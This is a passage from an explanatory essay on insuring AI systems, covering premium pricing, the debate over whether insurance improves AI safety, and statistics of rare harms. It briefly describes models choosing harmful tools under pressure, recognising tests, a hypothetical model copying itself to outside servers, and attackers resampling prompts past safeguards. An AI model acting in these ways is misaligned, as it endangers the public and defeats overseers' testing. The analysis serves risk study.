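In the fraud example, suppose the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance that drift will raise the miss rate to 10% for the whole year. The detector would then miss about 200 frauds, 100 more than the guarantee allows, and the insurer would pay about €50,000. At a 10% chance, this adds €5,000 to the expected payout. With the remaining 90% probability, the expected payout is the €140 from sampling error, which adds €126. The total is about €5,130, and drift accounts for more than 97% of it.

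Most of the price therefore depends on the insurer's judgement about drift. If the vendor tested the detector on 20,000 frauds and found the same miss rate, the expected payout would fall by only about €100. If the insurer lowered its estimate of the probability of drift from 10% to 5%, the expected payout would fall by almost €2,500. The insurer can't get that estimate from the test, which took place before any drift, so it has to rely on the model's record over time, experience with similar products and an opinion about what fraudsters will do next. Even if frauds came in batches of ten, which would greatly increase the expected payout due to random variation, drift would still account for more than half of the total.

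The expected payout depends heavily on how quickly the client can retrain the model. Suppose drift again raises the miss rate to 10%, but the client restores the old rate after three months. The detector would miss about 50 frauds in the bad quarter and 60 in the rest of the year, or 110 in all, and the expected payout in such a year would drop from €50,000 to less than €6,000. Bärnreuther said that Munich Re looks at how fast a team can change its model, and that basically all its policies last one year. A short policy lets the insurer reprice or withdraw sooner, but it doesn't protect the insurer from drift that begins just after the policy starts.

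### From errors to a premium

An insurer has to put a value on each error. In the example every fraud costs €500, but real frauds vary in size, and a detector that misses mainly the large ones is worse than its miss rate suggests. False alarms also cost money. In *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, Ge and Zhu (2023) price the errors of a hypothetical AI test for Covid-19. They value a false positive as the work lost while a healthy person is in quarantine, and assume that productivity falls by 20% at home. For someone who earns €200 a day and isolates for ten days, the loss is 20% of €2,000, or €400. A missed infection needs a separate estimate because its consequences are different. Their model also adds a loss from uncertainty about the AI that the company cannot reduce by working harder, and multiplies the combined loss by the number of users.

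The threshold determines how many of the errors the insurer pays for. With the same assumptions as before, the expected payout on the fraud detector is:

| Guaranteed maximum miss rate | Payout due to chance | Payout due to drift | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4% | €2,220 | €6,000 | €8,220 |
| 5% | €130 | €5,000 | €5,130 |
| 6% | about €0 | €4,000 | €4,000 |

A guarantee of no misses, like FUGU's, would cost the insurer an average of €46,000 a year, mostly for errors everyone expected. Bärnreuther described a similar guarantee from a company that promises to find every fault in a customer's solar panels with no false alarms. Munich Re insured it because the company had plenty of data, and he said the price depends on whether the guarantee is set at 100% or 99%.

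The limit mainly affects the cost of drift. A limit of €25,000 halves the payout on the €50,000 loss and lowers the expected payout by €2,500. The cost of chance hardly changes, since a payout near €25,000 would be extraordinarily unlikely without drift.

The insurer then adds charges for its expenses and for unusually bad outcomes, as in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of how insurance affects companies' use of AI. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, use a similar formula:

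premium = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

Here E[L] is the insurer's expected loss, and CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The insurer chooses θ and λ. In the fraud example, the worst 5% of years all have drift, so CVaR₉₅ is about €50,000. With illustrative values of 20% for θ and 5% for λ, the premium is 1.2 × €5,130 + 0.05 × €50,000, or about €8,650. The charge for bad years again depends almost entirely on the insurer's opinion about drift.

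The price of a policy also depends on what else the insurer covers. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, found substantial correlations between the errors of models that share algorithms, training data or a foundation model (a general-purpose model that other products build on). Two of the researchers work at Munich Re and the third at Hartford Steam Boiler. To limit its exposure to correlated losses, Munich Re caps the total amount of fraud-model risk it insures, according to Bärnreuther. For copyright policies, it tries to have a mix of foundation models among its clients. A vendor might find cover expensive or unavailable because the insurer already covers too many similar products.

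### Why this works for narrow models

Fraud detection suits this method very well. Bärnreuther points out that thousands of credit card frauds happen every day, so an insurer can test a model thoroughly. Disputed payments eventually show which transactions were fraudulent, and each error costs about as much as the transaction was worth. When the model starts to deteriorate, the client can find out within weeks and retrain it.

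A mortgage model's errors are harder to measure, since defaults can take years to appear and a recession can cause them even if the model is good. According to Insurance Business' *AI makes mistakes?*, MKIII's loan-screening cover pays if defaults exceed the model's predictions specifically because of "excess errors" by the AI. The insurer therefore has to separate the model's mistakes from the effects of the economy, which is much harder than counting chargebacks. Munich Re's *Generating content with AI*, summarizing press coverage, says some insurers remain cautious about long-term exposure to this kind of risk.

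### Generative models

Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* explains that pricing is harder for generative AI because its tasks usually have no single correct answer. Two good summaries of a contract, for example, may have hardly a sentence in common, whereas a fraud detector's answer is right or wrong. People may disagree about the quality of an output or notice an error only later. The same model may also be good at one task and poor at another. Munich Re's example was GPT-4, a 2023 model that got top scores on verbal exams but could not solve complex programming problems. An average over everything a general-purpose model does would therefore be a poor guide to how it will perform for a particular customer.

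Munich Re responds by narrowing the problem. The insurer and the developer pick a single task and define which inputs the application will accept, for example by restricting the topics users can ask about. They agree on what counts as a hallucination, false information or harmful content, and test the model on a representative sample of inputs. If suitable test data is too sensitive to share, human feedback collected during use can partly replace it. Once every output has a score, the insurer can again estimate an error rate. The policy pays if the model misses its threshold and damage occurs.

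This is reasonable for a chatbot that answers questions about a single company's returns policy. It is less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, because nobody can say what a representative sample of requests would be. Scoring also adds errors. If reviewers miss a fifth of the hallucinations in a test, a true rate of 5% will look like 4%, and a larger sample won't fix that.

Munich Re extends the same approach to other harms. In Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance*, Berger said his team turns discrimination into an error ratio by choosing a measure of fairness and counting departures from it. For privacy, Munich Re suggests simulating many attacks on a model and using the share that succeed to estimate how often losses will occur. The insurer also needs to know how many people will attack the model and how good they are at it. Munich Re acknowledges that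 researchers' measures of fairness and similarity may not match what a court decides.

The developer of a foundation model may update it without telling the companies that have built products on it. An update can suddenly change the error rate and make the test record obsolete. Munich Re requires more monitoring from these clients and says it may respond to a decline in performance by suspending the cover, changing the guaranteed threshold or changing the fee. These responses protect the insurer, but the customer may lose its guarantee, or have to accept a weaker one, just when the product gets worse.

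Researchers are also trying to improve the statistics. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), written mainly during an internship at Munich Re, adapts conformal prediction to language models whose inputs differ from the calibration data.

### Agents

Agents make the cost of an error harder to predict. A chatbot's wrong answer does damage only if somebody relies on it, but an agent can delete a database by itself. Xu and colleagues argue that the insurer should price an agent's work for a particular customer and task, using a record of the agent's actions. An agent that can only read files can do little damage of this kind, but the same agent could cause very expensive losses if it had permission to move money.

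One pricing method scores each action, giving the most weight to whether it can be undone. It combines the scores with the value of the customer's exposed assets to estimate the probability and size of a claim, and then applies the deductible and limit. In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, its average pricing error was $569, compared with $17,700 when everyone who used the same product was charged the same price. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial customers underpaid by as much as $55,000.

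These figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers' own rules determined the size of the losses and there were no insurance claims to compare them with. On 5,000 real records of coding agents, the action score predicted failure only modestly better than chance, scoring 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A neural network trained on the same records did little better, at 0.676. The comparison between customers is more persuasive because it depends mostly on the fact that some of them have much more to lose.

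Xu and colleagues also prove that an insurer can learn to price these records from a finite number of examples if the agent has a defined role, with a fixed type of task and limited permissions. Without those limits, the records are too varied to compare. They conclude that "General-purpose agents are not insurable objects by themselves". Trout and colleagues are more willing to price agents from stress tests and evaluations, but they too want the insurer to keep checking the system after issuing the policy. In both approaches, the price applies to a particular deployment of a model, and the model's developer may not be a party to the contract.

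## Three views of what performance cover says about safety

An insurer that has priced a performance guarantee for a fraud detector knows a good deal about that detector. Specialists disagree about whether the insurer has also learned anything about AI safety. Their disagreement is part of an older debate about whether insurers make their customers more careful.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, argue that insurers can make AI safer. Their example is Benjamin Franklin's Philadelphia, where fire insurance rewarded safe building and punished reckless building. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, and Trout was a consultant for it.

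The opposing worry is moral hazard. A builder with fire cover has less to lose from a fire, so may take less care to prevent one. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, weighs this effect against the accidents that insurers prevent. Suppose an uninsured factory has ten accidents a year. Insurance makes it less careful, which would add three, but the insurer's inspections prevent five, leaving eight. Trout calls an overall reduction like this a "net regulatory effect". If the inspections prevented only one accident, the factory would have twelve, two more than without insurance.

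Besides carrying out inspections, an insurer can charge careless customers more, refuse them cover or pay for safety research. American car insurers even lobbied for compulsory airbags. Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces accidents overall, but they disagree about how often and for which risks.

### A proving ground for larger cover

Trout and colleagues see today's AI policies as the start of a much larger market. The highest limits they found were $50 million. They think that by 2030 a large company could buy billions of dollars of cover, split among several insurers, provided that insurers agree on standards and share their records of what goes wrong.

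Insurers usually enter a new market by selling small policies, waiting for claims and raising the limits as the data improves. Trout and colleagues think AI changes too fast for that. They use an estimate that the length of tasks agents can finish alone doubles about every four months, which is an eightfold increase in a year. Last year's claims would therefore come from agents that could finish only tasks an eighth as long.

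Their answer is to use test results as "quasi-actuarial data". Their premium formula multiplies the cost of a failure by its probability and by how much the customer uses the system. It then adjusts for the system's design, the industry and the risk that many customers will have losses at once, and adds a profit margin. The probability comes from performance evaluations, which give the system realistic work and count its failures. Red teaming, in which testers attack the system to make it do the worst thing they can, helps show how large a loss could be.

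Suppose a shop's AI agent grants 20 refunds it should have refused in 10,000 simulated conversations, a rate of 0.2%. The shop expects a million conversations a year, so the insurer expects 2,000 bad refunds, which would cost $80,000 at $40 each. A red team then spends a week trying to get larger refunds from the agent but never gets more than $500, because the payment software blocks larger sums. The insurer now has an estimate of the usual yearly loss and a rough ceiling on a single bad refund, even though the shop has never filed a claim. Both figures reflect this agent's own safeguards, whereas an industry average would include agents that have none. The figures will go out of date, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat the tests regularly, perhaps every quarter.

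An insurer that can measure risk this way can also reward customers for reducing it. American property insurers already do this by scoring each town's fire service from 0 to 105.5. A town that improves its equipment, training or water supply can earn its residents lower premiums. Trout and colleagues would like a similar score for AI agents.

Trout and colleagues' most encouraging precedent comes from anaesthesia. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began studying confidential claims files together to work out which practices prevented harm. Doctors who adopted those practices got premium reductions of 15% to 25%. Patient deaths fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and Trout and colleagues count the project as a major cause. Death and permanent brain damage also fell from 56% of claims to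 32%. This fits their argument because files that insurers kept for settling claims seem to have helped prevent the worst outcomes. However, each case involved harm to only one patient, and the insurers had many cases to study.

The argument's boldest step is from companies that use AI to companies that train it. Trout and colleagues call the market for insuring AI applications the "proving ground" for insuring the tail risks of foundation model developers. An insurer needs incident records, safety standards, audits, tests and monitoring to cover an AI refund agent, and would need them to cover a frontier model too. It can learn to use them on thousands of shops and banks, where the losses from its mistakes would be small enough to absorb. Frontier developers are too few to spread the risk across, so Trout and colleagues expect insurers to work harder at preventing losses. For the very largest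 disasters, they look to other sources of money, such as an insurer owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds and government support.

Trout and colleagues give performance guarantees a modest place in this plan and expect them to make up a shrinking share of AI cover. The practice behind them, in which an insurer tests a system and then stakes money on the result, would carry over. The paper has 37 contributors from insurers, universities, AI companies and elsewhere, but only Trout takes responsibility for every claim in it.

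### The sceptics' case from cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts to Washington to discuss how to expand the market for cyber insurance. Officials hoped insurers would use claims data to learn which security measures worked, then offer discounts to companies that adopted them. The market grew, but in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurance did little for security. Schwarcz is a professor of insurance law, and Wolff studies cybersecurity policy.

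Insurers found their customers' security hard to assess. Most rely on long questionnaires that ask, for example, whether a company encrypts its data or uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). A company can truthfully answer yes even if its encryption is poor or it has forgotten some old accounts. A proper technical examination might find these faults, but examinations are expensive and customers dislike them, so an insurer that insists on one may lose customers to a rival. Most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry. If two hospitals of the same size pay the same premium and one spends an extra $1 million on security, its insurer gets much of the benefit.

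Past claims were also a poor guide, because companies kept many attacks secret and attackers kept changing their methods. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, describe how insurance can hinder safety. After a cyberattack, the insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation, partly to keep the findings from opponents in a later lawsuit. These lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place. That may reduce the damages the insurer has to pay, but it also deprives the insurer of evidence about which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurers could do the same, or could demand symbolic safeguards that are mainly useful in court.

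Schwarcz had already made a more general case with Kenneth Abraham, another scholar of insurance law, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). Trout draws on their argument that competition discourages insurers from preventing losses. If an insurer spends $50,000 teaching a customer how to avoid accidents, a rival that spent nothing can offer the safer customer a lower premium the next year. Abraham and Schwarcz make an exception for specialised insurers, which can be quite good at reducing losses in the industry they know. Trout also cites a study of insurance against discrimination claims by employees, which found that insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits and did less to make the workplace fairer.

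Schwarcz and Wolff cite performance guarantees like Munich Re's as evidence that insurers can model AI failures in narrow fields where companies have used AI for some time. They expect insurers to be able to model crashes by self-driving cars too, since these are hard to hide and may happen often enough to provide useful data. But they say that performance guarantees don't address the safety risks that people hope liability insurance will reduce. No insurer has a large set of past cases in which a chatbot helped someone make a chemical weapon, and experts don't agree on the best safeguards against it.

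Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require companies to report incidents and to audit and test their systems. They admit that regulators would face many of the same difficulties, but they think waiting for insurers is worse. The United States did not pass a general law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Washington meeting.

Cyber insurance has defenders. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout and colleagues compare the share of premiums that the best-performing and worst-performing quarter of cyber insurers paid out in claims. The gap widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during the ransomware wave, and they think this suggests that the better insurers were preventing losses as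 well as pricing them. They also cite a survey of German businesses in which the cyber losses of insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Selection could also explain both comparisons, since companies with good security may have been more likely to buy insurance, and the better insurers may have been better at choosing those companies.

### Trout's accident matrix

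Trout's 2025 article accepts many of these failures but doesn't conclude that insurance is generally useless for safety. He thinks insurers do badly with some kinds of accident and well with others. To tell them apart, he asks whether the victim was a customer of the company that caused the accident or an outsider, and whether the accident was small and frequent or rare and very large. "Very large" means more than $100 million. The answers form a grid, which he calls the accident matrix, and he gives an AI example for each box:

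| | The victim is a customer | The victim is an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| **Small and frequent** | A user comes to minor harm by following a model's bad advice | A model reproduces someone else's copyrighted work |
| **Rare and over $100 million** | A coding agent bought from another firm puts a bug in a core technology platform, which causes widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down |

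The matrix leaves out deliberate attacks, because nobody can buy insurance for harm they intend to cause.

Most of the performance guarantees that Munich Re and Armilla sell cover small, frequent failures that affect customers. Trout expects insurance to add little to safety for such failures, because customers already punish bad products. In the earlier example, a detector that misses 6% of frauds instead of 5% can cost a bank an extra $100,000 a year. If the bank knows this, it will want at least $100,000 off the price of the worse detector, or it will buy the better one. The vendor therefore has a strong reason to fix the extra errors even without lawsuits or insurance.

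This works only if the bank can tell the two detectors apart. The economic research that Trout reviews suggests that companies take less care when buyers can't judge a product's safety. Companies' desire to protect their reputation often offsets this, but less so when competition is fierce. An insurer can help by backing a warranty. Any vendor can claim that its product is accurate, but an insurer that must pay for failures has a reason to check. In Trout's account, performance guarantees are therefore useful mainly because they help buyers recognise good products.

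An outsider can't put the same pressure on a company. If a model escapes from a test and wrecks the computers of a hospital that never bought the company's product, the hospital can't respond by paying less for it. The hospital can sue, but a possible lawsuit may not worry managers much when the disaster is unlikely to happen soon. If the chance is one in 200 each year, a manager who stays for three years has a 98.5% chance of leaving before it happens. Trout adds that people often treat very small probabilities as zero, and that young industries with no experience of disaster are especially prone to this. With insurance, the company has to pay for part of the possible future loss this year, through its premium.

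The studies of pollution insurance he cites give his argument some support. They found that insurance reduced harm from large accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, but that for frequent, minor pollution it helped slightly at best and sometimes made companies pollute more. The studies cover different countries and kinds of policy, so the size of the accident may not be the only reason for the difference.

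Insurers also try harder when they have more to lose. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. Armilla's limit is a quarter of that. An insurer can sell small policies, wait for some claims and then correct its prices, but it can't do this with a disaster that might bankrupt it. If Trout is right, performance cover is the wrong place to look for the effect of insurance on AI safety, and finding no effect there would be weak evidence about cover for catastrophes.

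### How Trout combines two of the views

Trout is also the lead author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so he thinks both that insurance adds little to the safety of routine products and that insurers should build a large market in covering them. These positions are compatible. Testing thousands of refund agents might not make any of them safer than the shops would have demanded anyway, but it would give insurers trained testers, standards and incident records to use when assessing a frontier developer. Most of the safety benefit would come later, if someone insured frontier developers against catastrophes, which Trout thinks is unlikely unless the law requires it.

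Trout says he works for AIUC in a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the think tank Institute for Law & AI. The company would probably gain if governments required more AI insurance, although he says it did not fund his 2025 article. His job gives readers more reason to be wary of forecasts, such as cover in the billions by 2030, than of the accident matrix, which draws on decades of economic research into accidents and liability.

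Trout, Schwarcz and Wolff all expect performance guarantees to do little for safety, but for different reasons. Trout thinks customers already demand accuracy, while Schwarcz and Wolff think the method works only for narrow, well-recorded uses. A finding that guarantees had made no AI system safer would fit both explanations, so evidence about insurers that cover rare disasters would be more useful for deciding between them.

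They also worry that insurers will reduce claims by legal manoeuvring instead of preventing harm, which Trout considers the worst failure of liability insurance. He recommends clearer and stricter liability, under which a company has to pay for certain harms whether or not it was careless. That would leave lawyers less to argue about and make prevention a better investment. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI in April 2025 criticise a draft report by California's policy working group on frontier AI for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the cost of the harm they cause. The comments argue that insurance probably won't do that unless the law holds companies liable. Without liability, a developer has little reason to insure against a disaster because it wouldn't expect to pay for the damage.

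### Four points of disagreement

The views differ on what can be learned from error rates. The insurer used the refund agent's tests to estimate a failure rate and a rough ceiling on a single loss. Trout and colleagues would use the same kinds of test on systems that can do far more damage, while Schwarcz and Wolff expect reliable predictions only in narrow fields with a record of use. Settling this would require knowing whether a model that makes few mistakes in ordinary work, or resists hired attackers, is also less likely to do something disastrous.

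People also disagree about which disasters a policy can cover. Someone who uses a model to commit an attack can't insure against it, but the model's developer, who didn't intend the attack, might want cover. Trout proposes that insurers cover developers for some chemical and biological disasters, which policies usually exclude. But Trout and colleagues advise ordinary insurers, for now, to exclude losses that start with a failure in a foundation model. If insurers follow that advice, they will get little early experience of paying for failures in the models they hope to insure later.

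If a policy covers disasters, the insurer still has to price that risk. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can do this well without a large set of past incidents. Trout thinks insurers price rare disasters fairly well once they know what kind to look for, but badly when they did not anticipate the kind, as with the terrorist attacks of 2001.

Even a reasonable premium might not change what developers do. If premiums depend on revenue and industry, as Schwarcz and Wolff predict, a careful developer pays as much as a careless one of the same size. Trout replies that even a crude premium raises the cost of deploying AI widely, so it could slow a company down without making each deployment safer. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard. Premiums and refusals affect only developers that need an outside insurer, and Trout expects the largest ones to insure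 themselves if the law allows it.

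## Whether a measured error rate says anything about rare, severe harm

Trout and colleagues disagree with Schwarcz and Wolff about what can be learned from error rates. Part of their disagreement is statistical and concerns how much anyone can conclude from a low error rate in a test about a disaster that didn't happen during it.

### Counting up to a rare event

Suppose a system has the same probability p of causing some harm each time someone uses it, and each use is independent. The chance of getting through n trials without seeing the harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, the highest plausible value of p is the one that would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

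(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

An insurer that tests a fraud detector on 2,000 frauds and never sees a particular failure can be fairly confident that it happens in fewer than one case in 667. That is good enough if each failure costs €500. To show with 95% confidence that a harm happens less than once in ten million uses, the insurer would need 30 million trials in which the harm never occurs. It would need 46 million for 99% confidence. If the harm occurred once during the test, even 95% confidence would require about 47 million trials.

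A test of 30 million agent tasks, at a dollar per task, would cost $30 million, more than the $25 million limit on Armilla's liability policy. Somebody would also have to check the results, and an automatic grader that wrongly reported a harm once in every 10,000 tasks would raise 3,000 false alarms.

One in ten million is not a strict standard for a popular product. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that developers typically test a language model on hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas the public sends deployed models billions of queries a day. At a billion queries a day, a harm with a one-in-ten-million chance per query would happen about 100 times daily. If any one of those could be a disaster, the 30 million clean trials have not shown that the product is safe.

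### Why real use differs from the test

The rule of three also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Tests of language models have the same problem as the batched cases in the fraud example. If another model writes the 30 million test prompts, many of them may be variations on a few thousand ideas, which would leave far fewer than 30 million independent trials.

Attackers cause a more serious problem because they don't choose their inputs at random. Suppose one phrasing in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. A random test will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and post it online for others. Attackers can also resend a prompt until it works. Jones and colleagues found that many prompts a model nearly always refuses still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. If that chance is 1%, then by the same rule of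 three, someone who sends the prompt 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Conditions also change. Insurers already worry about drift in narrow models, but a general-purpose model can also be given new tools, instructions and kinds of work. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) studied how much such details matter by giving models 5,874 simulated tasks involving cybersecurity, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems copying themselves. In each task, the model could use a safe tool or a harmful one whose consequences it had been warned about. The safe tool kept returning errors, and the researchers then added pressure, such as a deadline or a shortage of resources.

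Every highlighted model chose the harmful tool more often under pressure. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 79% of tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini chose it in 15.8% of tasks when its name sounded dangerous and 59.3% when its name sounded harmless, although the tool's function and the warnings were the same. These rates don't predict how often models would choose harmful tools in ordinary work, because the test applied pressure deliberately and the safe tool never worked. But an insurer that had tested o4-mini only with dangerous-sounding names would have badly underestimated how often it chose the harmful tool when the name sounded harmless.

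A general-purpose model can also sometimes infer from the wording or setting that it is being tested, whereas a fraud detector can't treat a test payment differently from a real one with the same details. In 2026, developers' system cards (the reports they publish with new models) described signs that some frontier models recognised when they were being tested. Testers can't assume that this recognition makes no difference to a model's behaviour, though it doesn't necessarily make the model behave better during the test.

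Suppose a model recognises 99% of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Of 30 million clean trials, only 300,000 then show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and the upper bound on the rate of harm rises from one in ten million to one in 100,000. If the model recognises every trial, the test gives no bound, and adding more trials of the same kind won't help. Tests can still reveal severe behaviour, as the break-in at Hugging Face during an evaluation showed, but a clean result is much harder to interpret than a bad one.

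### Accuracy and tail risk in mammography

Even without attackers or suspicious models, a system with fewer errors can have worse bad years. One way to measure this is the CVaR from the earlier premium formula, which is short for conditional value at risk. To calculate it at the 95% level, first find the loss that the total exceeds only 5% of the time. This cut-off is the value at risk, or VaR. For a loss Z that varies continuously, CVaR is the average of the losses at or beyond it:

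CVaR₉₅(Z) = E[Z | Z ≥ VaR₉₅(Z)]

Suppose that in 100 equally likely years, losses are €1 million in 95 years, €10 million in four and €60 million in one. The average annual loss is €1.95 million. Losses in the worst five years total €100 million, so their average, the CVaR, is €20 million.

*Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) applies this measure to AI systems that look for breast cancer in mammograms. Such a system gives each image a score, and its users choose a decision threshold, the score above which they call the woman back for more tests. A lower threshold catches more cancers but calls back more healthy women, so the same trained model can have very different error rates at different thresholds.

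A threshold that maximises accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. It flags an image only when the probability of cancer is at least one half. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki prove that, to minimise CVaR, the user should instead flag an image when the probability of cancer is at least

K / (K + L)

where K is the cost of a false alarm and L is the cost of a missed cancer, both averaged over the worst scenarios. In the worst 5% of their screening scenarios, a missed cancer cost 82 times as much as a false alarm. The threshold is therefore 1/(1 + 82), or a 1.2% chance of cancer.

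The study simulated two services. One screens 50,000 women a year, of whom 0.8% have cancer. The other examines 6,000 women with symptoms or suspicious earlier results, of whom 15% have cancer. The table compares the two thresholds in each service. Its overall accuracy figures are calculated from the study's reported rates and error counts.

| Service and threshold | Women flagged | Cancers caught | Overall accuracy | Average loss in worst 5% of scenarios |
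|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Screening, highest accuracy | 0.01% | 1% | 99% | $39 million |
| Screening, lowest tail risk | 15.9% | 67% | 84% | $22 million |
| Diagnosis, highest accuracy | 11.9% | 61% | 91% | $40 million |
| Diagnosis, lowest tail risk | 71% | 98% | 44% | $10 million |

The accuracy-maximising threshold carried 77% more tail risk in screening and 297% more in diagnosis, so an insurer that chose between the two diagnostic settings by accuracy would prefer the one with almost four times the tail risk. The threshold that minimised expected loss, the core of a premium, was better but still carried 51% more tail risk in screening and 74% more in diagnosis. A missed cancer cost on average only about ten times as much as a false alarm, so a user who considered only averages gave too little weight to the expensive scenarios.

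The costs come from 1,000 simulated scenarios based on malpractice and treatment data, since there is no record of claims against mammography AI. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume, for example, that 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim. The screening comparison also makes accuracy look a little less useful than it is, because no clinic would knowingly use a system that caught 1% of cancers, however accurate it was overall. The diagnostic result is more troubling because 91% accuracy sounds respectable.

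These losses are in the tens of millions of dollars, below the level insurers usually call catastrophic, and the insurer can act to reduce them. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki propose that it require the safer threshold as a condition of cover and check the system's logs to make sure the client uses it, though they find that a strict rule could cost some clients more in follow-up tests than it saved them. The insurer can do this because missed cancers appear in the test data and doctors know roughly what they cost. A fraud detector's test contains no such data about a biological attack, so an insurer can't find that risk by reweighting the errors in the test.

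### What a limit hides

Even if an insurer somehow knew the exact chance of a disaster, the policy's payout limit would keep most of the loss out of the price, as with the $500,000 policy earlier. Suppose two models have the same error rate and the same expected cost from ordinary mistakes, but one also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a €100 billion loss. That model's expected harm is €100 million a year higher.

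If the insurer's limit is €15 million, its expected payment for the dangerous model is at most €15,000 a year higher than for the other model. The difference is smaller if ordinary claims have already used up part of the limit. If the policy excludes the disaster, the difference is zero, and the two models should cost the same to insure.

The extra charge for bad years doesn't change this much. The disaster accounts for one-fiftieth of the worst 5% of years, so it adds at most €15 million/50, or €300,000, to the CVaR of the insurer's payments. With the 20% and 5% charges from the earlier pricing example, the premium rises by at most 1.2 × €15,000 + 0.05 × €300,000, or €33,000. Without a limit, the same formula would add €220 million. Capital rules may not help either, because regulators typically require an insurer to survive a once-in-200-years loss, and this loss, taken on its own, is expected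 only once in 1,000 years.

The limit also affects how hard the insurer will look for the danger. Suppose tests costing €50,000 would reveal which model was dangerous. Refusing to insure that model would save the insurer an expected €15,000 a year at most, so the tests would lose money over a one-year policy. If the discovery led the developer to fix the model, everyone else would be €100 million a year better off on average. With a €1 billion limit, the insurer's expected saving would rise to as much as €1 million, and the tests would be worth the cost.

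### Forecasting failures from small samples

Besides counting failures, testers can forecast some rare ones before they happen, using a method from Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Anthropic. The method uses the randomness in a language model's answers. The same prompt may produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next, and the chance of a harmful answer is called the prompt's elicitation probability. If a tester tries each prompt once, one with a one-in-a-million chance and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance will probably both look safe, even though the second is a thousand times more likely to produce a harmful answer.

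The researchers estimate this probability for each test prompt, either from the model's own word probabilities or by sampling many answers. They then examine how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches, they find that, for large n, it roughly follows

−ln Q(n) = c × n⁻ᵏ

They estimate the constants c and k from the ten riskiest prompts in the test and use them to extend the curve. Suppose −ln Q is 16 for the riskiest prompt in 100 and 12 for the riskiest in 1,000. Multiplying the number of prompts by ten has reduced it by a quarter. If the pattern continues, the forecasts are:

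| Riskiest prompt in | −ln Q | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 (tested) | 16 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1,000 (tested) | 12 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 9 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 6.75 | 1 in 850 |

A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no harmful answers. But according to the forecast, 100,000 prompts would probably include one that draws a harmful answer about once in 850 attempts, and a determined attacker could easily make that many attempts.

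The researchers tried this on prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method of fitting a standard curve to all the prompts. They also had some success forecasting what share of system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) would lead the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

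A tenfold forecasting error could turn a €100,000 expected loss into €1 million, but even a forecast that far off is much more informative than a test that finds no failures. The method might therefore let insurers use much smaller samples than the rule of three requires, but this has not yet been shown for rare, severe harm. The forecasts covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and the models dated from 2024. In most of the misuse experiments, a harmful answer meant one particular sentence or keyword, not a complete set of working instructions. The researchers also assumed that later prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts, and that attackers would not adapt to the model's answers.

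An insurer would also have to test for the harm it wanted to forecast. Jones and colleagues could extend their curve because they had measured the chance that a model would give dangerous chemical instructions in response to hundreds of prompts. Knowing that a detector misses 4% of frauds, or that a chatbot gets 5% of refund questions wrong, provides no data for that curve. The method helps insurers willing to run dangerous-capability tests, but it doesn't make the error rate in a performance guarantee any more useful for forecasting severe harm.

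### Do more reliable models behave more safely?

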